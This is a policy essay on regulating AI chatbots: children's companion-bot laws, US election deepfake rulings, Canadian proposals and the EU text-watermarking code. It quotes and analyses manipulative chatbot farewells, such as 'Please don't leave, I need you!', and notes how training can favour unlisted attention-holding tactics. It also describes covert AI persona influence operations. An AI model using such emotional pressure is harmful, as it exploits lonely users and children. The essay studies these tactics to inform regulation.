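Laws protecting minors usually require companies to block sexual content, give parents controls and prevent emotional manipulation, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from seeking help from adults or offering points for continuing to chat. Most of these laws require "reasonable measures" against such behaviour, so a company that took sensible precautions might not be liable for a single bad reply. Connecticut's stricter law forbids a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

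The laws also differ in which products they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses and other narrow functions, such as video game characters.

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and forbids them in conversations with anyone under 18. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or opinions, or that it has an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery or sexually explicit material, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general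 can sue, and a court could award damages, shut down the chatbot or order the company to destroy data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California took a different approach in September. According to Levy, its new law makes developers evaluate the dangers their chatbots pose to children, document what they did to remove those dangers and have an outside auditor check that they comply. Developers therefore have to look for dangers themselves, including any that legislators did not foresee. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* adds that companies must check users' ages, restrict advertising and the use of data, and provide default settings that only a parent can change.

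Chinese regulators have proposed rules for adults as well as children. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and forbade companies to make dependence a design goal. It also required companion services to let users leave easily and to stop promptly when asked. The final wording may differ.

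### One farewell under both kinds of rule

In the farewell experiment, Jessie told some participants, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Suppose a commercial companion app sends this message to a 30-year-old man in Brussels who has just said goodnight.

The message probably uses a manipulative technique, because it exploits his sympathy and politeness. It may also be deceptive, since nothing happens to the app when one user logs off. But participants who received the same message stayed only 26 seconds longer than those who received a polite goodbye, and most of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply still insisted on leaving. An authority could hardly find that this substantially distorts behaviour, or that losing half a minute of sleep is a significant harm, so the message on its own does not break Article 5(1)(a).

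If the app sends such messages every night for a year, he might stay up late, neglect his friends and come to depend on it. His case would then fit the Commission's example of a harmful companion quite well. The authority would still have to show that the app's behaviour plausibly caused his decline, even though the loneliness that led him to download it might have caused the decline anyway. Records from many users would help show this, especially if the company had tested different farewells and found that one led to compulsive use.

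Suppose the user is 15 and lives in New York in 2027. The message appears to break the new law the first time the app sends it, because it suggests that the chatbot has emotions and a real relationship with a child. The attorney general can act before the child becomes ill. If the user is 30, the law does not apply, and most other state laws do not limit emotional pressure on adults, who may be just as lonely.

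The result is less clear if the app sends the 15-year-old the hint, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." This does not flatter the child, encourage secrecy or plainly claim an emotion. None of the features Levy describes obviously covers it, though another item in the law might. Yet the hint kept people in the chat more than twice as long as the plea, so New York's list may be better at catching the tactic that offends people than the more effective one.

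### Objections to laws on children's chatbots

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules. But its report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), argues that legislators are copying policies that failed for social media. It objects to mandatory age checks, content restrictions, time limits, bans for all minors and vague definitions of harm. It also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and does little for children.

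The objection to age checks is that companies would have to collect more personal information from everyone, including adults. Ambrose would instead have parents mark a device as belonging to a child, and require apps with age-restricted content to check for that mark. This would be cheap and much better for privacy, but it protects only children whose parents set it up, and the children most attached to a chatbot may be those whose parents are least attentive. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the state laws on minors, because they apply when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a child, and do not require it to estimate everyone's age.

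The complaint about vague wording is harder to answer. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 12-year-old shows a companion chatbot a poem and it replies that the second verse is lovely, it has expressed an opinion and may have flattered the child. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold or exclude teenagers. Supporters consider the breadth a strength. Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country".

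Laws that vary from state to state are a real problem, as the differences between Connecticut and its neighbours suggest. Large companies can reduce the problem by following the strictest law everywhere, as Anthropic did with Europe's watermarking rule, but small ones may find that too expensive. A federal law would be a neater solution, but Congress has passed little regulation of AI, so for now states must mostly choose between uneven protection and none.

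Ambrose also advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or perpetuate the idea that chatbots are addictive. The farewell study shows that a chatbot can delay people who have said they want to leave, and a legislator may reasonably object to that without calling it addiction. The study followed people for only minutes, so it does not establish addiction.

Ambrose is right to doubt warning labels as a remedy for flattery, because they did not reliably reduce a chatbot's influence in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But that result complicates the rest of the argument, because if warnings do not work, lawmakers who want to reduce the influence of flattery have more reason to restrict the flattery itself.

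The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. ITIF recommends rules for conversations about suicide, standards for chatbots that offer licensed professional services, and better parental controls, all of which appear in some of the state laws. It also recommends requiring disclosure of paid content, although a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference in the e-book experiment.

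### Precision and coverage

A list of forbidden behaviours is easy to enforce because an inspector can test for them from outside. The researchers who audited farewells needed only accounts, a script and somebody to read the replies. Chai's replies to goodbyes were manipulative 13.5 per cent of the time. If an app gave forbidden replies at that rate and an inspector said goodbye in 20 separate conversations, the chance of at least one forbidden reply would be 1 − 0.865²⁰, or about 95 per cent. If a law protects only children, the inspector needs test accounts that the app will treat as a child's, but the method is otherwise the same. The inspector also doesn't have to read anyone's private conversations.

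To establish significant harm, an authority applying the European standard would need medical or financial evidence, comparisons between users and probably the company's own records. It could justify this effort for a large company suspected of serious harm, but not for every small app that tries to keep users from leaving. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban's threshold as high and some of its elements as highly subjective. A company that wants to obey the law therefore learns less from the standard than from a list of forbidden behaviours.

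Companies can get around a list of forbidden behaviours without intending to. Suppose a developer trains its model to keep conversations going and filters out every reply that claims an emotion. Training will then favour whatever else holds people's attention and passes the filter, such as promising to tell the user one more thing, even if nobody at the company thought of that tactic. A general standard covers the new tactic from the first day, provided that somebody can show the harm, because it does not depend on the words used.

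Lists also cover only the products their drafters had in mind. A campaign bot that texts voters does not count as a companion under most states' laws, and a shopping assistant may fall under the exception for business uses. Article 5(1)(a) applies to both. Older consumer law in the United States also sets general standards. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Those cases may show sooner than the European ban whether a broad standard can work against a chatbot.

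Lawmakers can combine a general standard with a list of forbidden behaviours. European consumer law already has both a general ban on unfair commercial practices and a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. For companion chatbots, a blacklist could cover behaviour that inspectors can test, while the general ban could cover serious harm from unlisted tactics. Outside consumer law, small harms to many people would still be largely uncovered unless legislators lowered the threshold of significant harm or let authorities add up the effects across people.

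The wording of each item also matters. A ban on claiming emotions covers one way of delaying a user. A rule that a chatbot must let people go once they say goodbye, similar to the one in the Chinese draft, would cover all six tactics in the farewell study and be just as easy to test. It could protect adults without restricting what a companion says before the goodbye. It would need an exception for emergencies, because a goodbye from someone in despair may be a sign of suicidal intent, and the chatbot should not then simply let them leave.

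## Election rules and the limits set by free speech

Election law covers campaigns, unlike most laws on companion chatbots. American states have been adding rules on AI to it since 2019, when Texas and California passed the first. The *Tracker* maintained by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, shows such laws in five states by the end of 2023 and in 33 by October 2026. That total includes Hawaii, whose law a court has struck down, and Massachusetts, whose law expired in 2025. *The First AI-Saturated Election*, by Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu, gives the same total; its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026).

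In every state that passed such a law, legislators from both parties supported it. They moved quickly, as people who worry about the control dilemma advise, but several of the laws have since failed in court.

### What the state laws cover

Most of the laws concern deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did or said. The laws usually let a campaign publish a deepfake if it adds a disclaimer, and some states prescribe the disclaimer's wording and type size. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, Colorado also requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates even with a disclaimer.

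Many of the laws apply only near an election, most often in the last 90 days, though Texas uses 30. Some require proof that the person meant to deceive voters, while others also cover people who should have known the content was fake. News organisations, platforms and obvious satire are usually exempt.

Enforcement varies just as much. In most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

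Suppose Anna Berg were running for mayor of an American city, and her opponent published a fake recording of her promising to double bus fares. In most of these states he would need to add a disclaimer if the election was near. If his bot texted 40,000 voters that she had made the same promise, most of the laws would not apply, because there would be no fake image or recording. They also wouldn't cover a bot that argued honestly but very persuasively against her tram.

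Legislators had some reason to start with images and sound, because people treat them as evidence that something happened and a fake recording is easier to define than a misleading argument. But the experiments on persuasion found large effects from text conversations, so the states have regulated the most visible use of AI in campaigns and left out one that may be more effective.

A law could instead apply to messages based on their purpose. Chiacchiaro (2025), in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, uses the term "electoral communications" for messages in which candidates or campaigns inform voters about a candidate, try to win their votes, or tell them when, where and how to vote. A law based on this definition would cover a campaign's chatbot as well as its videos, but not messages from anonymous supporters or foreign governments.

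### How American courts test a rule on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech especially strongly, including much that is false. States can punish fraud and defamation, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that even a deliberate lie does not lose protection just because it is a lie.

Courts ask first whether a rule depends on what people say. A city that bans loudspeakers after ten at night is regulating noise. If it bans only loudspeaker messages about the tram, the rule is content-based. If it bans only messages against the tram, that is viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow.

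A content-based rule usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The state must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest adequately. A required disclaimer is compelled speech, because the government makes people say something they did not choose to say. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to such requirements too, even though they may seem milder than a ban.

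### The rulings on California, Hawaii and Montana

| Law | Main requirement | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deepfakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election; satire needs a disclaimer | Permanently blocked |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms must remove or label deepfakes that users report | Permanently blocked |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Criminal penalties for some election deepfakes | Struck down |
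| Montana SB 25 | Disclaimer on AI content meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters | Blocked only for the people who sued |

The California cases began with a video posted in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and, that September, signed both California laws. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing.

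Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2839, the state's election deepfake law, provisionally in October 2024 and permanently in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing 2024 phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that harmed a candidate and allowed those that helped one. It also let anyone who received a deepfake sue, even if it had not harmed them, and allowed suits against people who had only reposted it.

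Mendez rejected the idea that the exception for satire solved the problem. The disclaimer it required was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that it "would kill the joke". California had also failed to show that fact-checking, public education and existing laws would not work. He suggested narrower rules that might survive, such as a ban on false statements about when, where or how to vote, or a law allowing only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

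AB 2655 instead failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to give users a way to report deepfakes, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label deepfakes that met its definition. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez ruled for the platforms and content creators who had challenged the law.

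In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to reinstate AB 2655. The state argues that the law does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about posts that meet the law's definition. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that Section 230 protects that choice. It adds that platforms would have to judge posts about at least 866 candidates in 2026 and possibly several hundred thousand elected officials.

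Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by amending the statute. That might not save the law, because other challengers also rely on the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Huang and Liu described both California rulings as under appeal in October 2026, although the appeal briefs filed that spring concerned AB 2655. California enacted another law on election deepfakes, AB 502, in September 2026, according to Public Citizen.

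Judge Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, finding that the state had not shown that teaching voters about digital media and politics would be less effective than the law (The Washington Times, 2026). The law also relied on the enforcement agency's judgement of risk, which the judge thought could lead officials to pursue some political views more than others. Huang and Liu mention an appeal only in the California cases.

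Wiley attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to a failure to exempt satire, but this only partly explains the California defeat. A full exemption would have protected Kohls's video, but the law would still have punished only unflattering fakes, and Mendez would still have asked why milder measures were not enough.

The Montana case shows that such a law can affect ordinary political speech. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters mailers with AI-generated pictures of state legislators. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes one picture that criticised support for a higher fuel tax by showing a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. It was obviously not a photograph of a real event, but candidates and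 their allies still complained to the state's election regulator.

Montana's law covered AI-generated content that showed a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or otherwise deceive voters. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), campaigns could not run such content within 60 days of an election without a disclaimer. Images drawn by hand did not need one.

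The day before a court hearing in August 2026, the regulator said the complaints should be dismissed. Judge Susan Watters still found that Bartel and the committee had good reason to fear enforcement (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). On 16 September she temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law against them, but everyone else in Montana must still comply.

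Minnesota's complete ban also remains in force. A federal appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026 because a legislator who opposed it had waited 16 months before asking, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court based its decision on the delay, which gives little indication of whether the ban is constitutional.

Strict scrutiny is especially difficult for early rules to pass. A state has to prove that milder measures would fail, and a legislature that acts before a problem is widespread has seldom had time to try them. California might have done better if it had first paid for fact-checking through one election and recorded which deepfakes still deceived voters. In the United States, rules designed to gather evidence are therefore a sensible first step for legal as well as practical reasons.

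### AI in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of the laws. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), using figures from the journalism institute Poynter, put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 per cent of the advertisements in the new count.

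Not all of this was deceptive. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others used it to invent a monologue for an opposing candidate. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions videos of Spencer Pratt saving Los Angeles as Batman and a deepfake showing the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romantic trio with two Democratic congresswomen. Viewers could hardly have mistaken the Batman videos for real events, and a law with California's wording would not have covered them anyway because they flattered the candidate.

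By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent did not disclose it, as Fortune reported that month, so voters could not rely on a label to tell them which videos used AI. The unlabelled videos did not necessarily break the law. Some states have no law requiring a disclaimer, some videos may have appeared too early to need one, and harmless generated scenery may not need one either.

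These figures cover advertisements and videos but not the private conversations of the text-messaging bots that campaigns were trying out. Researchers know least about such uses of AI, which the state laws also leave out.

### Huang and Liu's case against rules on speakers and content

Huang and Liu argue that separate constitutional and technical limits make rules aimed at speakers and content unworkable. They expect strict scrutiny, the limits on compelled speech and the ban on viewpoint discrimination to defeat most existing laws. They also argue that watermarks, text detectors and signed records of a file's origin cannot reliably identify AI-generated election content at scale, and that each fails where it is most needed for enforcement.

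If they are right, fixing one problem will not be enough, because a state might write a neutral disclosure rule and still be unable to tell who was ignoring it. The European Union has roughly this problem with its labels for published text.

The technical argument is weaker for a campaign that puts its name on an advertisement. An investigator can ask the campaign for its invoices and original files, or question the person who made the video. The Wesleyan researchers also found many undisclosed AI videos, though nobody knows how many they missed. The argument is much stronger for a hundred anonymous accounts that post a few sentences each, because an investigator has no obvious person to question.

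Judges have so far accepted the constitutional argument against three laws, at least provisionally: California's AB 2839 and the laws of Hawaii and Montana. The argument is less certain to succeed in future cases, because the judges ruled on particular wordings and no appeals court has yet upheld their reasoning. Most of the state laws have not faced a full constitutional challenge.

Huang and Liu would therefore move the duties from speakers to distributors and intermediaries. There are far fewer of these, and a network can detect patterns across accounts. The field experiment on everyday chatbot use also suggested that a message's reach deserves more attention than its wording.

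They concede that such duties are also open to constitutional challenge, so they narrow the proposal. This weakness is serious, and federal law creates another. AB 2655 imposed a duty on distributors, and a court struck it down under Section 230. A platform that must decide which posts are deceptive is still enforcing a rule about content, and it has a reason to delete lawful posts to avoid being sued.

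A duty that depended on the number of messages would have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge. For example, a state could require anyone who sends bulk texts to register with the telephone company, whatever the texts are about. Berg's opponent could then find out who had sent 40,000 texts against the tram, and the company would not have to judge whether any of them was true. But voters would still not know whether they were talking to a machine.

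### Whether a narrow disclosure rule could survive

Supporters of disclosure can point out that American political advertisements must already identify who paid for them. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld disclosure requirements like these. It applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny because disclosure helps voters judge a message and does not prevent anyone from speaking.

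California asked Mendez to treat its disclaimer the same way. He refused, writing that a rule compelling non-commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny, even if it is meant only to increase transparency. But his case involved satirists and a notice that could cover the whole screen. A short line at the end of a paid advertisement interferes much less with the campaign's message.

California's AB 2355 comes close to this. It requires political committees to state, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The statement does not accuse the advertiser of deception. If a state required it for flattering and hostile advertisements alike, opponents could not easily call it viewpoint discrimination. The requirement would probably survive a court challenge, but this is far from certain, because opponents could still object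 that it singles out political content.

The rule about voting procedures that Mendez suggested could be more useful against bots, and it need not mention AI. A ban on knowingly giving voters the wrong polling date would cover a text message, a leaflet and a fake recording, and a court could check the facts without judging anyone's opinion. The ban would leave almost all political argument alone, including arguments that mislead in other ways.

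The closest equivalent to "paid for by" for a campaign chatbot is an opening sentence identifying the speaker as an AI and naming the campaign. This adds one line to a long conversation. Requiring the campaign to disclose the bot's instructions as well would be more informative, and in an experiment such a disclosure halved the bot's effect. That result might make the rule harder to defend in an American court, since a campaign could say that the state was making it argue against itself.

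### Paid chatbots as election advertising in Canada

Canadian courts have upheld limits on campaign spending to keep elections fair, so Canada has options that the United States does not. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Hause Lin's brief for the Mila research institute in Quebec, proposes regulating persuasive chatbots mainly through the existing Canada Elections Act. Lin also worked on the election experiments in which chatbots changed voters' stated intentions.

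Under that Act, an election advertisement must name whoever authorised it, and large platforms must list it in a public register. Elections Canada, the electoral agency, counts an online message as advertising only if it has a placement cost, meaning someone pays, or normally would pay, to put it in front of an audience. A chatbot that runs on a party's own website, or reaches voters through the party's own emails or texts, has no placement cost, so it can canvass without naming its sponsor.

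Lin's first proposal needs no new law. Elections Canada could announce that a campaign incurs a placement cost when it pays another website to host its chatbot, pays a platform to promote it, or pays an intermediary for each conversation. The advertising rules would then apply during election periods and the regulated period before them. Elections Canada has already interpreted the Act similarly for paid influencers.

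The brief also compares the computing cost of each conversation to the price of an advertisement. This comparison is less convincing, because a campaign also pays for each telephone call its volunteers make, and paying for a call does not make it an advertisement. Without the comparison, Berg's texting tool would probably stay outside the advertising rules, because her campaign sends the messages itself.

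The cost of a chatbot used in an election, including development before the election, already counts towards a campaign's spending limit. Lin wants campaigns to report these costs separately so that auditors can compare them. This would be easy to do, but a spending limit does least to restrict cheap methods. If each conversation cost ten cents, for example, a campaign could buy a million conversations for $100,000.

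The other proposals need legislation. A partisan chatbot would have to disclose throughout the conversation that it is an AI and who sponsors it. This rule would apply year-round. Sponsors would also keep a written record of what the bot may promote, which claims it must avoid and when a person takes over. Elections Canada or the commissioner who enforces the Act could ask for that record.

The record may be the best idea in the brief, because an official who suspects a bot of misleading voters could start with its instructions instead of reading thousands of private conversations. A dishonest campaign could hand over a false version, but the official could check it by talking to the bot. The technical half of Huang and Liu's argument also has less force against the brief's proposals, since they apply to known sponsors who already file accounts.

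### GoLaxy and covert foreign influence

A foreign government that tries to influence an election in secret doesn't file financial accounts or name a sponsor. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice disrupted a Russian network of AI-generated people on X, including a "Sue Williamson" and a "Ricardo Abbott" who praised Russia while posing as ordinary Americans. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* discusses this network alongside a more ambitious system from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology firm.

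Documents leaked from GoLaxy in September 2025 described a "Smart Propaganda System" of artificial personas that would build psychological profiles of their targets, adapt their messages in real time and fill search results with invented material. One file showed that the system had targeted 117 members of the US Congress.

The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build and whom it was interested in, but weaker evidence of influence. A firm has good reason to exaggerate its product to customers, and a profile of a politician does not show that anyone changed the politician's mind. Profiling may also add less than the documents suggest, because personalisation contributed little in the largest persuasion experiments. Such operations do occur, however. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts for Americans about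 tariffs, AI policy and data centres.

American law only partly covers the use of AI in election campaigns. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the campaign finance laws, declined to write binding rules on AI in 2024. It said only that existing prohibitions on misrepresentation apply whatever technology a campaign uses. According to The Regulatory Review, those prohibitions cover candidates and their agents, but not political action committees, foreign states or private firms that run personas from abroad.

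Prosecutors have used other laws, including those on economic sanctions, money laundering and unregistered foreign agents. They can act only after finding an operation, and people in Beijing or Moscow are unlikely to appear in an American court. State laws that require bots to identify themselves apply in principle, but a covert operator will ignore them. In January 2026 the Department of Justice created a task force to challenge state laws on AI.

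Of the two limits that Huang and Liu describe, the constitutional one does little to prevent action against GoLaxy itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The technical limit is a serious obstacle, because somebody first has to distinguish GoLaxy's personas from the Americans they imitate. A rule requiring every user to prove their identity would also affect Americans, who have a right to speak anonymously about politics.

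Access to platforms' data would help with that search. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of coordinated manipulation each year and to let approved researchers study their data. No American law requires this. In October 2025, members of Congress had to write to platforms to ask how many bots they had.

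## How rules are kept up to date

Legislators can make a law easier to revise by putting only the lasting duty in the statute and leaving the details to documents that other bodies can change more quickly. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers to mark generated text as well as is technically feasible, but it doesn't mention watermarks or tokens. The 200-token threshold comes from the code of practice on transparency, and the exemption for translations comes from the European Commission's guidelines. If watermarks improve, the threshold can fall without a vote in the European Parliament.

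### Who can change what

| Part of the rule | Who can change it | How long the latest version took | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in the AI Act | European Parliament and national governments | About eight months | EU courts |
| Guidelines | European Commission | About ten weeks from draft to final text | EU courts, if a case reaches them |
| Code of practice | Experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office | About seven months | European Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments |
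| Marking method | Each provider | No fixed time | National authorities |

The AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and legislators adopted the following summer, amended the Act. It gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. This transition period helps companies that have to rebuild an existing product, but it delays the protection for the public.

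A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule at set intervals. According to the European Commission, the AI Office must review the transparency code at least every two years and can propose a faster procedure for updates. Two years is a long time in this field, but a review can also come too early to be useful, as the Commission's review of the Act's banned practices did for most countries in May 2026.

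The Act also provides for supervised trials, called regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under an authority's guidance. If the company follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act. The firm that sells Anna Berg's texting tool could use a trial to test whether a watermark is detectable in 100-token messages, and the results would help whoever next revises the threshold. The transparency code permits these trials but does not require them, so authorities learn only about the methods companies choose to test.

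Some of the code's terms adjust without a formal revision. Signatories must adopt new technical standards as these emerge, and they may restrict their text detectors to experts until better methods become standard. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks. A provider that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities. Without these two rules, older text could become untraceable when a provider improves its watermarking or closes down.

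### The transparency code, draft by draft

Six independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 180 companies, civil society groups, academics and public bodies. Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess led the work on marking, and Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan the work on labels. Drafting began on 5 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026), and the first draft appeared six weeks later.

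Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) said in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had not had enough time to work out detailed proposals on every issue. They asked for advice on how to mark software code and very short texts. After hundreds of participants and observers had commented, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) made everything they had identified as going beyond the Act voluntary in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The final version followed on 10 June 2026.

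| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply a model to other providers | Must build marks in | Encouraged to build marks in | Encouraged to build marks in |
| Signed certificate that AI wrote a text | Required | Encouraged | Dropped |
| Very short text | Open question | No watermark where it would be unreliable | No watermark below 200 tokens |
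| Proof that an alternative method is good enough | Not specified | Independently verified benchmarks | Recognised benchmarks, or internal tests until these exist |

The table shows that the demands on companies mostly shrank, which supports the view that industry weakens rules it helps to write. But the changes had different causes. The exemption for short text has a sound statistical basis. The certificate would have let people prove that AI had written their text, but few people who wanted to hide this would have used it.

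The change for model suppliers had a legal reason. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that Article 50 binds only providers of systems, so the first draft went further than the Act. The final wording fits the Act better, but it leaves the small firm behind Berg's tool responsible for a watermark that only the company running the model can add.

The last row of the table gives the most reason for suspicion. For now, a company that wants to use a different marking method can rely on its own documented tests, which a national authority may review. The drafters had some excuse, because no recognised benchmark existed and requiring one would have blocked new methods. But companies know far more about their marks than the authorities do, and the code makes testing by outside experts optional.

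Civil society groups also had some success. WITNESS objected that the second draft's metadata rules did not address privacy, and the final code tells signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of any extra metadata they record. The first draft had also required companies to log or fingerprint their output where other marks were not enough. The final code makes this optional and limits how long companies may keep the records, which protects users and saves companies money. WITNESS had less success with its request for stronger public reporting. Providers must show their compliance documents to authorities on request, but they do not have to publish them.

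The Commission published every draft, so outsiders can check what changed and judge the reasons. They can't do this when a company revises its own usage policy and publishes only the result.

### Signing, or finding another way

On 8 and 9 July 2026 the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Companies could therefore rely on it throughout the EU to show that they complied with the Act. They had been able to sign since June, but their signatures would take effect only if the code was found adequate. A company may sign the section for providers, the section for deployers or both, but it must accept all of any section it signs.

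The European Commission's running list (2026) has 95 signatories to the section on providers and 192 to the one on deployers. About half of those that had signed by the end of July were small, recently founded companies. The providers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, but not xAI or Amazon. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. None of them appears to be a political party, so the organisations most likely to publish campaign posts have not yet signed the code.

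A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has broken no law, but it must satisfy Article 50 by other means. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), it may have to compare its measures with those in the code and explain the differences. It may also receive more requests for information. Reed Smith adds that authorities may reduce a fine because a company followed the code. Authorities can still investigate a company that signs and find that its marks don't meet the Act's requirements.

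Critics of voluntary commitments object that companies can ignore or abandon them. This is a fair criticism of safety frameworks, since OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. It applies less to the transparency code, because a company that withdraws its signature is still bound by the legal duty and loses the easiest way to prove that it complies. The opposite worry, that the code will be too binding, may be more serious. If signing is much cheaper than devising an alternative, small firms will treat the code as law, although no parliament voted on its details. The Commission's finding that the code is adequate provides some public control, but the Commission also appointed the drafters, through its AI Office.

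Meta's decisions suggest that the content of a code also matters. In 2025 it refused to sign the separate code for general-purpose AI models, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Euronews, 2025). Meta signed the transparency code in July 2026, shortly before fines became possible. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta warned that different labels could overwhelm users, and both companies, Meta and Google, complained of growing regulatory complexity. These complaints are weak evidence that the companies didn't get what they wanted, because companies tend to complain about regulation whatever its content.

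### What the rule changed and what the delay cost

The clearest sign that the duty affected companies' products is how differently they treated text and images. Companies had been marking images voluntarily for some time. OpenAI began attaching signed metadata to images with DALL·E 3, and in May 2026 it also started adding Google's SynthID watermark, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. By contrast, OpenAI was reluctant to release the text watermark it had developed by 2024. Anthropic says that it and several other major providers are now adding text watermarks to comply with the AI Act.

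Anthropic announced its watermark twelve days after the duty took effect, which supports its explanation that the law was the reason, although a company might prefer to blame the law for a feature that some customers dislike. Google is a partial exception, because it had already watermarked text voluntarily for about two years. The law therefore seems to have spread an existing method among companies that had little commercial reason to adopt it. It is still unknown whether this has made anyone harder to deceive, particularly as most voters cannot use the detectors.

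The flexibility created uncertainty for companies. The final code came out 53 days before the duties applied, the finding of adequacy was complete 24 days before, and the final guidelines came out 13 days before. A company that wanted to be on the first published list of signatories had a week to read the guidelines and sign. The Commission responded to complaints about the timing by saying that the code's publication date did not change the date in the Act. Even the four-month transition period was uncertain when the code appeared in June, because legislators had not yet formally adopted the Omnibus.

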